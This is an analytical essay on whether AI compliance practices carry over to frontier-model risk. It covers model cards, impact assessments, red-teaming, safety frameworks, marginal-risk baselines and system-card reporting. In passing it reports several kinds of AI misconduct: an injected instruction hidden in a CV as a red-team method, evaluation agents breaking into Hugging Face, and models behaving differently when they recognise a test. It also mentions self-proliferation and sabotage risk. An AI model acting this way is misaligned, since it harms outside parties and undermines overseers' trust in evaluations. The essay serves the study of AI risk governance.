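# Do compliance processes built for current AI risks carry over to frontier model risks?

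## What are these compliance processes, and what counts as a frontier risk?

A compliance process is a routine by which an organisation checks its work against a rule or standard and keeps a record that others can inspect. Companies that build or sell AI use four: the model card, the impact assessment, red-teaming and the management system. In AI, all four developed in response to harms already seen in working products, such as face recognition that fails on darker skin or a chatbot that produces abuse. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, must now also judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, and whether it could escape human control.

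### The four older processes

Imagine a company that sells a model for ranking job applicants. An employer uploads a few hundred CVs and gets back a score for each. The obvious danger is that the model marks down women, older people or some ethnic group at thousands of employers at once. The company has all four processes in place, and real firms come close to this. Eightfold AI's *Responsible AI* describes the hiring-software firm's ISO certificate, yearly outside bias audits and two bias tests on every model update. One test computes an impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the model selects divided by the share it selects from the most favoured group. If the model picks 30 of every 100 men and 21 of every 100 women, the ratio is 0.7, below the firm's minimum of 0.80. For the other test, engineers change one attribute on a real, anonymised CV, such as gender or a career gap,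 and score it again.

The model card is the developer's own description of the model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed it as a record of one or two pages that accompanies a trained model on release. It has nine parts, from the model's version and intended uses through metrics and data to ethical considerations and caveats. They cared most that developers break test results down by group and by combinations of groups, and they use a hiring case to explain why. In 1976 Emma DeGraffenreid lost a suit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people, but missed that the women were white secretaries and the Black workers were men in the factory. A hiring model could likewise have good figures for women and for Black applicants but poor ones for Black women.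 The card mainly serves people outside the company, such as an employer deciding whether to buy the model, a regulator, or a rejected applicant looking for a remedy.

An impact assessment starts from a particular use of a system and the people it affects. Canadian federal departments that want to automate a decision complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A department that gets at least 80% of the mitigation points has its risk score reduced by 15%. For example, a hiring system with a risk score of 95 would have 56% of the maximum, which is Level III, "high impact". The deduction would lower that to 48%, which is Level II. The level determines the department's duties, including the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement in decisions.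 Officials complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before the system goes live. If they don't know an answer, they must pick the lowest-scoring option, which on a risk question makes the system appear safer.

A private vendor would more likely follow ISO/IEC 42005, the International Organization for Standardization's guidance on impact assessment (ISO, 2025). The concerns in its introduction are unfair or discriminatory outcomes, environmental harm and job losses. The vendor's team considers intended and unintended uses, then the affected parties and foreseeable misuse, and finishes with a formal approval. The decision is whether to go ahead with this use, and with what protections.

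*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces red-teaming from military war games through cybersecurity to AI, and recalls that few people in AI without a background in either field knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes the core meaning of red-teaming as "methodically probing" a system "as an adversary would", though with generative AI it increasingly includes provoking the model into wrong or unwanted answers. *Organization Matters* (2025) also counts audits for discriminatory classification. At the hiring company, a tester, either an employee or a contractor, might hide an instruction to the model inside a CV, or look for wordings that make it penalise a mother's years at home. The tester produces a list of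 failures, which informs the decision about what engineers must fix before release. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team warns against confusing this with benchmarking, which scores a model on a fixed set of tasks.

The management system governs the other three. ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO (2023) describes as the first such standard for AI, sets requirements for how an organisation establishes, runs and keeps improving its handling of AI, including the scope of the system, the needs of interested parties and the duties of leadership. An outside auditor who visits the hiring company looks for evidence that somebody owns the bias test, that it runs on schedule and that managers review the failures. The aim is to prevent neglect, such as a test that nobody runs because everyone thinks someone else is running it. The company uses the audit to make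 decisions about roles and resources, and customers use the certificate to help decide whom to trust. Workday, another seller of software for employers, presents its certificate as a sign of quality in its "overall Responsible AI governance program". The certificate applies to that programme, so a buyer should not treat it as a finding that any one model is fair.

### Frontier risk and the tests for it

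Frontier risk means catastrophic harm from a frontier model, mainly through weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. Published definitions give similar figures for financial damage but differ more on deaths. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes harm on the scale of tens of thousands of lives lost or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and also includes severe disruption of the political order, such as a war between states. In September 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described large-scale devastation directly caused by a model. *ANCHOR* (2026), a study of whether AI agents will assist malicious users, interprets Anthropic's definition as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that would not have occurred without the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) uses the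 same dollar figure but describes the human harm as "the severe harm or death of many individuals". EU law uses the term "systemic risk" and ties it to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the EU's code of practice was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties related to systemic risk.

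The boundary between frontier risks and older concerns is less clear than these sums suggest. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests frontier models, records that Cohere and NVIDIA both list unlawful discrimination among the risks in their frontier policies. Shevlane and colleagues, by contrast, left out harm from models that do important work badly, because existing tests of accuracy and robustness already suit it. The choice of which risks to include affects any verdict on whether the older processes carry over. A developer that counts discrimination as a frontier risk can reuse the hiring company's bias test almost unchanged, but that test provides no information about bioweapons risk.

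A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something catastrophic. Shevlane and colleagues presented it as an extension of existing tests for bias, toxicity and truthfulness. They listed nine capabilities to test for, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and self-proliferation, meaning that a model breaks out of its environment and runs copies of itself elsewhere. They distinguished what a model can do from what it is inclined to do, which needs separate tests. As a rule of thumb, they suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

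A hiring company's impact ratio measures what its model ordinarily does across many applicants, whereas a capability test looks for the most a model can do when testers try hard to draw it out, a process called elicitation. OpenAI's 2023 framework therefore has evaluators test versions of the model that they have fine-tuned for the relevant misuse. Its scale for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats also depends on uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's chances of creating such a threat. A model is "low" risk if it is about as useful as a textbook or a search engine, and "high" if, among other things, its help would enable anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create such a threat.

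### How frontier safety frameworks arose

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for identifying, assessing and limiting frontier risks, including what it will do in response to test results. METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* in September 2023. Under METR's proposal, a developer should state which capabilities its present safeguards could not handle, how it will test for them, what protections it needs, when it will pause, and how outsiders can check that it keeps its word. In METR's example, a model could guide a would-be terrorist through biology protocols, so the developer must be able to stop users from getting that help and stop thieves from taking the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If it can't stop users from getting the help, it should not deploy the model, even internally. If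 it can't prevent theft of the weights, it should secure them as best it can and develop no further models with such capabilities until its security improves.

Anthropic published the first such policy the same month, with safety levels loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. In late October, days before a summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a set of nine practices for developers to choose from. It describes model cards as something frontier companies already used, and "responsible capability scaling", the government's name for the new kind of policy, as a process made specifically for frontier AI. OpenAI followed in December with a framework that allowed release only of models that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards, and further development only of those that scored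 "high" or lower.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies turned these experiments into a shared commitment. They agreed to publish a framework, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also draws on older practices. The signatories undertake to red-team for "severe and novel threats", to report capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses much as a model card does, and to assign roles and resources as a management system requires. Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM instead summarised its existing AI governance practices and published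 no framework for severe risks.

### What carrying over would mean

We can use three separate tests to judge whether IBM's answer is adequate or irrelevant, which the word "reuse" doesn't settle.

The form test checks whether developers still use the same document or procedure. This is easy to observe but proves little, since the hiring company could quickly add a heading on biological weapons to its model card.

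Under the validity test, a process carries over only if it measures the new risk. A dangerous model should produce a worrying result, and a reassuring result should be good evidence that the danger is absent. In 2023 the UK government wrote that many relevant properties of models had no accepted evaluation method, and that nobody knew how reliable or predictive the existing methods were. METR argued for policies that rely on such tests, but conceded that the tests might miss early warnings or constantly raise false alarms.

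A process passes the decision test if its result can change whether a developer trains a model, uses it in-house or releases it. This requires someone to decide in advance which result leads to which action, and someone with the authority to carry it out. Canada's questionnaire passes in its own field because the score determines which duties apply. Anthropic also tied test results to a decision in its first policy. It promised not to deploy a model at its third safety level if expert red-teamers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse, and contrasted this with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming", although the testers and their methods could be the same under either commitment.

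A process can pass one of these tests and fail the others. If a measurement is valid but no manager has to act on it, someone can still use it later. A binding threshold on an invalid measurement is probably worse than having neither, because it can lead a developer to release a dangerous model with a signed record that it was safe.

Those who expect the older processes to help argue that an organisation learns useful things by running them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says established risk management helps organisations rank which risks to reduce first, track whether anyone has reduced them and make internal decisions. It also warns that some new frontier practices fit poorly with established risk management or may undermine it. On this view, a company that already knows who signs off a release and where the test records are is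 better prepared than one that must work this out when a dangerous model is already awaiting a decision. The main reservation, also from this paper, is that existing AI standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, mostly address narrow systems built for one task.

The opposing view is that familiar procedures will reassure people without protecting them. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed published exercises and concluded that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) adds that testers drift towards risks that are easy to measure, suit regulatory compliance or have already caused public controversy. A catastrophe that has not happened yet fits none of these descriptions, so testers are likely to neglect it.

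Compliance work may also take staff time away from testing. People who can judge both a laboratory protocol and a language model are presumably rare, and they can't run tests while they are gathering evidence for a certificate. How much this matters depends on whether the same people do both jobs, since a firm that hires separate compliance staff spends more money but may lose no testing time. Some in the industry would have the opposite worry, that frontier testing might crowd out other work. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the press release from Seoul, Cohere's chief executive Aidan Gomez counted disinformation, data security and bias among "the most pressing concerns" and wanted priority for the risks most likely to cause problems.

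Each expectation can be right about a different part of the same process. Suppose the hiring company's red team moves to a frontier developer. The team could bring its habit of logging every attempt, its contracts with outside testers and its right to hold up a release, and all three could be useful from the first day. But a model that can plan a cyberattack would still pass the team's tests with trick CVs.

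## Which assumptions of the older processes fail for frontier models?

Trick CVs are a good test of a hiring product because the company knows what the product is for. Much of older risk management relies on this kind of knowledge, such as who uses a system and how often it goes wrong. An Oxford-led paper by Ziosi and colleagues goes through established risk management stage by stage, from planning to mitigation, and lists 39 open problems for frontier AI, sorted into three types. Nineteen arise because established risk management doesn't fit frontier AI, so a company could follow the standard and still have the problem. Another 12 are failures of implementation, where the standards are adequate but companies apply them badly or not at all. The remaining eight lack scientific consensus. Auditors can push companies to fix failures of implementation, but they can't certify a method that nobody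 has. The counts are only a rough guide, since an area may have few listed problems because researchers have barely explored it.

### Intended use and the line between producer and user

Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, a general guide to safety in standards, a manufacturer begins by identifying what a product is for and who is likely to use it. NIST, the US standards agency, also asks organisations to record why they are building an AI system and the relevant facts about where it will be used. The hiring company could do this in a paragraph, but a frontier developer can't. The same model drafts cover letters, repairs software and explains virology, so describing its purpose as "general assistance" would rule out almost no uses.

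The older standards also cover foreseeable misuse, so Ziosi and colleagues class misuse as an implementation problem. They report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. The label seems a little generous. One assumption behind capability tests, according to Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024), is that evaluators have thought of every way a model could cause harm. They think evaluators who work with experts might achieve this for human attackers, but they are more doubtful about models that act on their own, which may find routes that no human has considered.

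EU law partly addresses this problem with two definitions. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that a system is "high-risk" because of its intended uses and predictable misuses in fields such as employment. A general-purpose model has "systemic risk" because of its capabilities, which the law presumes to be high if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A hiring product would be high-risk, while the model underneath it could pose a systemic risk before anyone had built a product on it. Regulators can use the systemic-risk definition to decide which models to examine, but it doesn't specify which harms the developer should look for.

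Another problem is that a company can be both a customer and a producer of a frontier model. ISO/IEC 42001 has an organisation determine its role in relation to an AI system, for example as producer, provider or customer. Suppose the hiring company fine-tunes a frontier model on its own CVs. It is now the developer's customer and also the producer of a new version, whose safeguards may be weaker than the original's. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that the stronger reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, makes misuse more practical if users can get round its safeguards, and that later fine-tuning can weaken those safeguards further.

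Ziosi and colleagues call the boundary problem a misfit. There is no standard method for listing what a composite system depends on or who is responsible for each connection, so hazards can go unnoticed where two companies' work meets. One proposed fix is an AI bill of materials, which lists a system's components. It would help the hiring company trace a fault to its supplier, but it wouldn't show what the components can do together. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, points out that an attacker could combine several models that had each passed a safety test individually.

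### Severity times likelihood

Safety engineers describe a risk by how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for monitoring AI risk over time, combines these into expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability over a set period. On this definition, a model's risk isn't fixed, because the same model becomes riskier if its developer gives it more computing power or deploys it in a more sensitive setting.

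Aviation has the records to make such a definition usable. US guidance allows a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how engineers can derive such a figure from accident statistics. If aircraft systems cause a tenth of accidents, they cause about four per 10 million flight-hours. The safety objective became fewer than one per 10 million. A large aircraft might have 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion flight-hours. The US rule on terminology, FAA (2024), defines a failure as "extremely improbable" if nobody expects it during the total operational life of all aircraft of a type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 333 years to reach a billion hours.

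Nobody has comparable records for pandemics or loss of control caused by AI. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, as stand-ins for risk. Kasirzadeh compares Anthropic's first policy to a measurement model in statistics, in which researchers infer something they can't observe from things they can. Catastrophic risk is the unobservable quantity here, and the observable ones include scores on weapons-related tasks and red-teaming results.

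Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons. The risk depends not only on whether a model can do this, but also on how many people would try, what else would stop them and how well the safeguards work. Two equally capable models can both cross the threshold, but if one developer monitors every user and the other lets anyone download the weights, the second model is surely more dangerous.

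Ziosi and colleagues regard the reliance on capability thresholds as another misfit, because a threshold mainly captures whether a harm is possible. It is hard to say how strong a safeguard should be if nobody has linked it to a specific way people could be harmed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Microsoft 10% on a criterion of this kind. Under Microsoft's framework, thresholds and safeguards should together bring risk down to an acceptable level, but the framework includes no risk modelling to show that they do. Thresholds do have an advantage, because a developer can test for a capability before anyone gets hurt, whereas a probability guessed without data may only look more rigorous.

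Researchers are trying to fix this by estimating the missing factors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a possible attack into steps and uses historical frequencies, case studies and expert review to estimate each step in a world without language models. It then estimates how much the models change each step. As an invented example, suppose criminals make 1,000 ransomware attempts a year on small firms, 5% succeed and each success costs $200,000, for a yearly loss of $10 million. If AI raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 8%, the loss becomes $24 million, so AI has added $14 million.

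*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the approach to several kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware against small businesses. Cybercrime suits the approach well because there is so much data on past crimes to use as a baseline. But according to the method's own description, scenarios in which humans lose control of AI have no such baseline, because they couldn't happen without AI.

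### A baseline that moves

The added $14 million is an example of marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a model and the risk at some baseline. Comparing against a baseline is often reasonable, and easier than estimating the total risk. European transport regulators do this when they require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, provided that developers state the increase in absolute terms. Absolute terms matter because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

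Measuring a new model's risk against a baseline that includes other AI models can hide growth in total risk. Suppose that each new frontier model raises the risk of a catastrophic attack by 10% compared with the best model already available, and that every developer considers a 10% increase tolerable. After ten such releases, the risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times the original risk, although no developer reported an increase of more than 10%. If they had all used the starting point as their baseline, the tenth would have reported an increase of about 160%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns that using existing models as a baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in total risk.

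Developers already allow for such comparisons. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

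These clauses have some justification. If attackers can already use a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on a second model may prevent few attacks, and only the company that adds them pays for them. But Williams and colleagues point out that a company can seldom see all of a rival's safeguards, and it may overestimate what the rival's model can do. Some harms also increase with the number of users, so a second unprotected model would add to them even if it were no more capable than the first. Williams and colleagues doubt that an aviation regulator would let a company lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

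Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reduce the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Its 2026 policy no longer makes that commitment unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause, the least careful will set the pace. The company instead promises to say when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if their marginal risk (the amount they add to the industry's total) is small. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve any decision to proceed that depends heavily on marginal risk. These rules make it harder to hide a rise in absolute risk, but they don't limit the rise.

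A simpler repair is to use a fixed baseline. One of Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons compares a model's help with what a team could do using only the best AI of 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers often leave it unclear which kind of baseline they use, and recommends that they say so. Ziosi and colleagues treat the whole issue as one of implementation, which seems right for disclosure, since a company can name its baseline now without any new science.

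### An average for bias, a worst case for capability

A bias audit and a capability test can both produce a percentage, but they measure different things. If the hiring company tries its model on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the model selects 300 of the men and 240 of the women, the selection rates are 30% and 24%. Their ratio is 24/30 = 0.80, exactly the minimum, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.69 to 0.93. With 100,000 people in each group and the same rates, the interval would be 0.79 to 0.81. More testing makes the estimate more precise because the company wants to know an average. An average also suits the harm, because the harm builds up over thousands of ordinary decisions and one strange CV that fools the model hardly affects it.

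Now suppose that a frontier developer has a model try to break into a secured test network. It makes 100 independent attempts and fails every time. Its average success rate is zero, which sounds perfect. But if the true chance of success on each try is p, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that the result can't rule out with 95% confidence, we set this equal to 5%:

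(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The upper bound is therefore about 3% per try. At that rate, there is a 95% chance that at least one of another 100 tries would succeed. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but 100 failures aren't enough to establish that.

The worst case matters here because an attacker can ignore failed attempts. An applicant who is unfairly rejected gains nothing from the model's fair treatment of everyone else, but a hacker who fails 99 times and then gets in has succeeded, and can share the method. The average can also mislead if success depends on the wording of the request. If one prompt in 1,000 always works and the others never do, the average success rate is 0.1%, but anyone who finds that prompt can succeed every time.

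The chance of at least one success over many attempts is a better measure of danger for some threats than for others. Hackers can often retry with little effort and see at once whether they got in. Someone trying to grow a pathogen may need weeks for each attempt and might not recognise the one correct set of instructions among a hundred, so the measure overstates that danger. But attackers learn from their failures, so their attempts aren't independent and later ones may go better than the first.

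To bring the upper bound down to aviation's one in a billion, the developer would need about three billion tries without a success. Aircraft makers don't fly three billion test hours. Their engineers can instead calculate an average probability per flight-hour from the known failure rates of components. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the FAA's current circular on the subject, covers calculating this probability and justifying the data and assumptions behind it. A language model has no components with known failure rates, so its developer can't make the same calculation.

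The test network may also not represent a real one well. Barnett and Thiergart note that failure on a test task is reassuring only if a model must be able to do that task before it can do the dangerous one. If the model could do the dangerous task another way, even three billion test failures would be little evidence that it is safe.

### Control before release

The older processes place the main decision just before release. In the standard sequence that Ziosi and colleagues describe, a company assesses the risk, reduces it, assesses it again and releases the product once the risk is acceptable. This works for the company that makes the hiring model because the model can't reject anyone until an employer uses it.

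A frontier model can do damage before it is deployed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published that August, describes the company's response. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run remained on hold. The company also moved risky work into stronger isolation and began monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models above a certain capability use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it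 covers.

The pause passes the decision test because the evidence changed what OpenAI trained and when. However, OpenAI acted after an incident. Most developers have published little about how they decide whether to use a model internally. Ziosi and colleagues count this as an implementation problem and cite researchers who suspect that developers may largely lack such procedures. Anthropic now promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has already analysed publicly. The analysis would let outsiders check Anthropic's judgement, but staff may have been using the model for a month by then.

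Release still matters a great deal when a developer publishes the weights, because the developer can't take them back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges that a comparison at release can't determine how much harm will follow, and proposes predefined triggers for evaluating the model again.

### Learning from incidents and tests

Older risk management processes assume that small failures happen often enough for people to learn from them. ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on AI risk, recommends incident reports on similar systems as a source of possible events, and IEC 31010, a general standard on risk assessment, has organisations compare predicted outcomes with actual ones. The hiring company can make this comparison every quarter. If the model has marked down applicants with career gaps, the complaints and selection rates will probably show it, and engineers can fix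 the fault before the next quarter.

Older processes rely on learning from past incidents, but a frontier developer can't wait for engineered pandemics before adjusting its safeguards. Public databases of AI incidents depend largely on voluntary reports, and tend to contain the incidents that attracted attention rather than the most likely or most severe ones. Ziosi and colleagues list the search for unprecedented events as an area where older processes don't fit frontier AI. Studying near misses can partly make up for the lack of precedent. The break-in at Hugging Face was far from a catastrophe, yet it led OpenAI to change how it trains models. The EU also requires reports of serious incidents. But near misses are less useful for biological weapons, because the first clear sign that a model has helped could be the attack itself.

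Frontier developers therefore have to rely on tests for evidence that experience provides elsewhere, which is reliable only if a system behaves in use as it did in the test. A company that makes hiring software can roughly meet this condition by testing with CVs like those that employers upload. Evaluators of frontier models may allow less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will have, so a model can become more capable after the test without retraining. Frontier models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it was for older systems.

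One fix is a safety margin, in which the developer acts before test results reach the level it considers dangerous. The EU's code of practice requires such margins, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers' frameworks differ in how large their margins are and how often they test. How wide a margin should be is partly a scientific question with no agreed answer, and Ziosi and colleagues list the design of valid, repeatable capability tests among the problems that lack consensus. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so that safety would not depend on that judgement alone.

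### What still holds

Risk can still be defined as severity times likelihood, even where nobody can yet estimate the likelihood. Developers need that definition to explain why a capability matters more in a model with downloadable weights. The instruction to reassess risk after adding safeguards also still applies, as long as developers start assessing during training. For products built on a frontier model, it is still right to assess the intended use and measure average outcomes. For example, if the hiring company replaces its old model with a frontier one, it should still compute the impact ratio.

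Another old assumption, that removing a hazard is better than guarding against it, may suit some frontier risks better than current ones. Safety engineers prefer removal to guards, and guards to warning labels, because guards fail and people ignore labels. For a language model, the closest equivalent to removing the hazard is leaving dangerous material out of the training data. According to research that Ziosi and colleagues cite, this may produce models that robustly lack knowledge in complex fields such as science and engineering, but it works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxicity.

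## Have model cards become usable reports on dangerous capabilities?

Outsiders mostly learn how a developer trained and tested a model from a document the developer publishes at release. When model cards were new, one or two pages were enough. Frontier developers now publish system cards, which can run to more than 200 pages and cover the model, its safeguards and its safety tests. The extra pages help only if outsiders can use them to check whether the model is dangerous.

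### From two pages to two hundred

Mitchell and colleagues presented their template at a conference in January 2019 with two completed examples, one for a model that detects smiling faces and one for a model that detects toxic comments. Each model did one task, so its card could show how often it made mistakes, and for whom. The hiring company could fill in the template just as easily. It could use the field for out-of-scope uses, which was inspired by warning labels on food and toys, to tell schools not to rank pupils with its model, and another field to give the score that an applicant needs to get an interview.

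In practice, developers left many of these fields empty. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found that most heavily downloaded models on Hugging Face had a card. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least. Model cards were therefore already weakest on the subjects a sceptical reader would care about before they had much to do with catastrophic risk.

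Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, shows how much model cards have changed. The two names refer to the same model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser safeguards.

| The 2019 template | The September 2026 card |
|---|---|
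| Model details | A short introduction to the two versions |
| Intended uses, users and out-of-scope uses | A reference to a separate usage policy |
| Training data | A few paragraphs on general sources and filtering |
| Results by group | About seven pages on political bias, stereotyping and elections |
| Metrics and decision thresholds | Test scores that count as "notable", and capability thresholds |
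| Ethical considerations and caveats | Chapters on harmful requests and the misuse of AI agents |
| No equivalent | 31 pages on catastrophic risks under Anthropic's scaling policy, 14 on cyber, 49 on whether the model behaves as intended and 27 on its welfare |

The seven pages on bias and related topics are several times the length of an entire original model card, so that subject has shrunk only as a share of the whole. Coverage of intended use has shrunk more. The table of contents lists no test of hiring decisions, so an employer who wants to rank CVs with Fable 5.1 would have to run one. That gap is probably unavoidable for a model with so many uses, but it means the card is now useful to different readers. The chapters on catastrophic risk are most likely to help regulators, rival developers and specialists in weapons or AI safety.

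### What a reader needs to check a claim

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 40% on a virology test and concludes that the model couldn't help anyone build a weapon. To judge this conclusion, a reader would need to see a sample question, because 40% on textbook facts is less worrying than 40% on repairing a failed experiment. The score also depends on elicitation, including which tools the model had, how many attempts it got and whether it refused to answer. The reader would also need to know how human experts scored, because if they average 22%, the model is well ahead of them. Finally, the reader would need to know whether the developer said in advance which score would change its conclusion, since otherwise it might have concluded the same thing from a score of 60%.

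STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, turns such needs into a checklist. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the reporting independently. All three researchers then settled disagreements and invited the companies to object.

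Together, the reports met 16 of STREAM's 23 criteria at least in part, and 8 of those in full, but no report met all 16 for any one test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best was 11 of 23 and Google's was 5 of 19. These were among the most detailed reports available, and the companies wrote them before STREAM existed, so they had not ignored an agreed standard. Still, most of the criteria cover information that the testers must have had, such as the number of questions and who graded the answers.

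None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues found no sample questions, no full account of elicitation and no concrete description of a result that would have disproved the developer's conclusion.

Small omissions can mislead readers about a score. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find faults in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had used a version with a single correct answer per question, so the equal scores did not show that the models were equally good at this. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later had both models pick out every correct answer, which is much harder, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but it could have warned readers that the easier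 version might hide a difference.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed progress but not whether the new model was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison was flawed on one test because the experts had faced a harder format than the model. Even so, learning that a model is about as good as an expert would lead a regulator to ask different questions than learning that it is better than the developer's last model.

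### Before and after safeguards

A reader also needs to know which version of the model the developer tested. Suppose two models each give useful answers to 2% of dangerous requests when their safeguards are on. With the safeguards off, the first still answers 2% because it lacks the knowledge to answer more, but the second answers 70%. Both developers could publish the same reassuring figure, even though the second model would be more dangerous if someone bypassed its safeguards or stole its weights.

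Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, therefore want developers to report both figures. A weak model that refuses nothing may be safe to release for now, although its developer should improve the safeguards before building a stronger one. If a capable model refuses reliably, it may be safe to offer through a monitored interface, but its developer shouldn't publish the weights. Neither figure fully measures the risk, because testers may miss some of a model's capabilities and can't try every way of evading its safeguards.

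Bowen and colleagues reviewed what companies had disclosed and singled out OpenAI's card for o1 as a good precedent because it compared the model with and without safeguards. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards on, although customers could remove the safeguards from some versions by fine-tuning them. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but didn't say how often that version still refused, and it reported no results with safeguards on. Meta's disclosure on weapons risks from Llama 3.1 was one sentence saying that it had detected no meaningful uplift.

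Anthropic's September 2026 card is better on most of these points. Anthropic gave its expert testers web search, research tools and a "helpful-only" version of the model with the safeguards removed. It admits that this version still occasionally refused or underperformed. The card has separate sections on the model's cyberattack capabilities and on how well its safeguards against cyberattacks work. It reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the updated Virology Capabilities Test, compared with an expert average of 0.221. However, readers must consult earlier cards for fuller descriptions of some biology tests.

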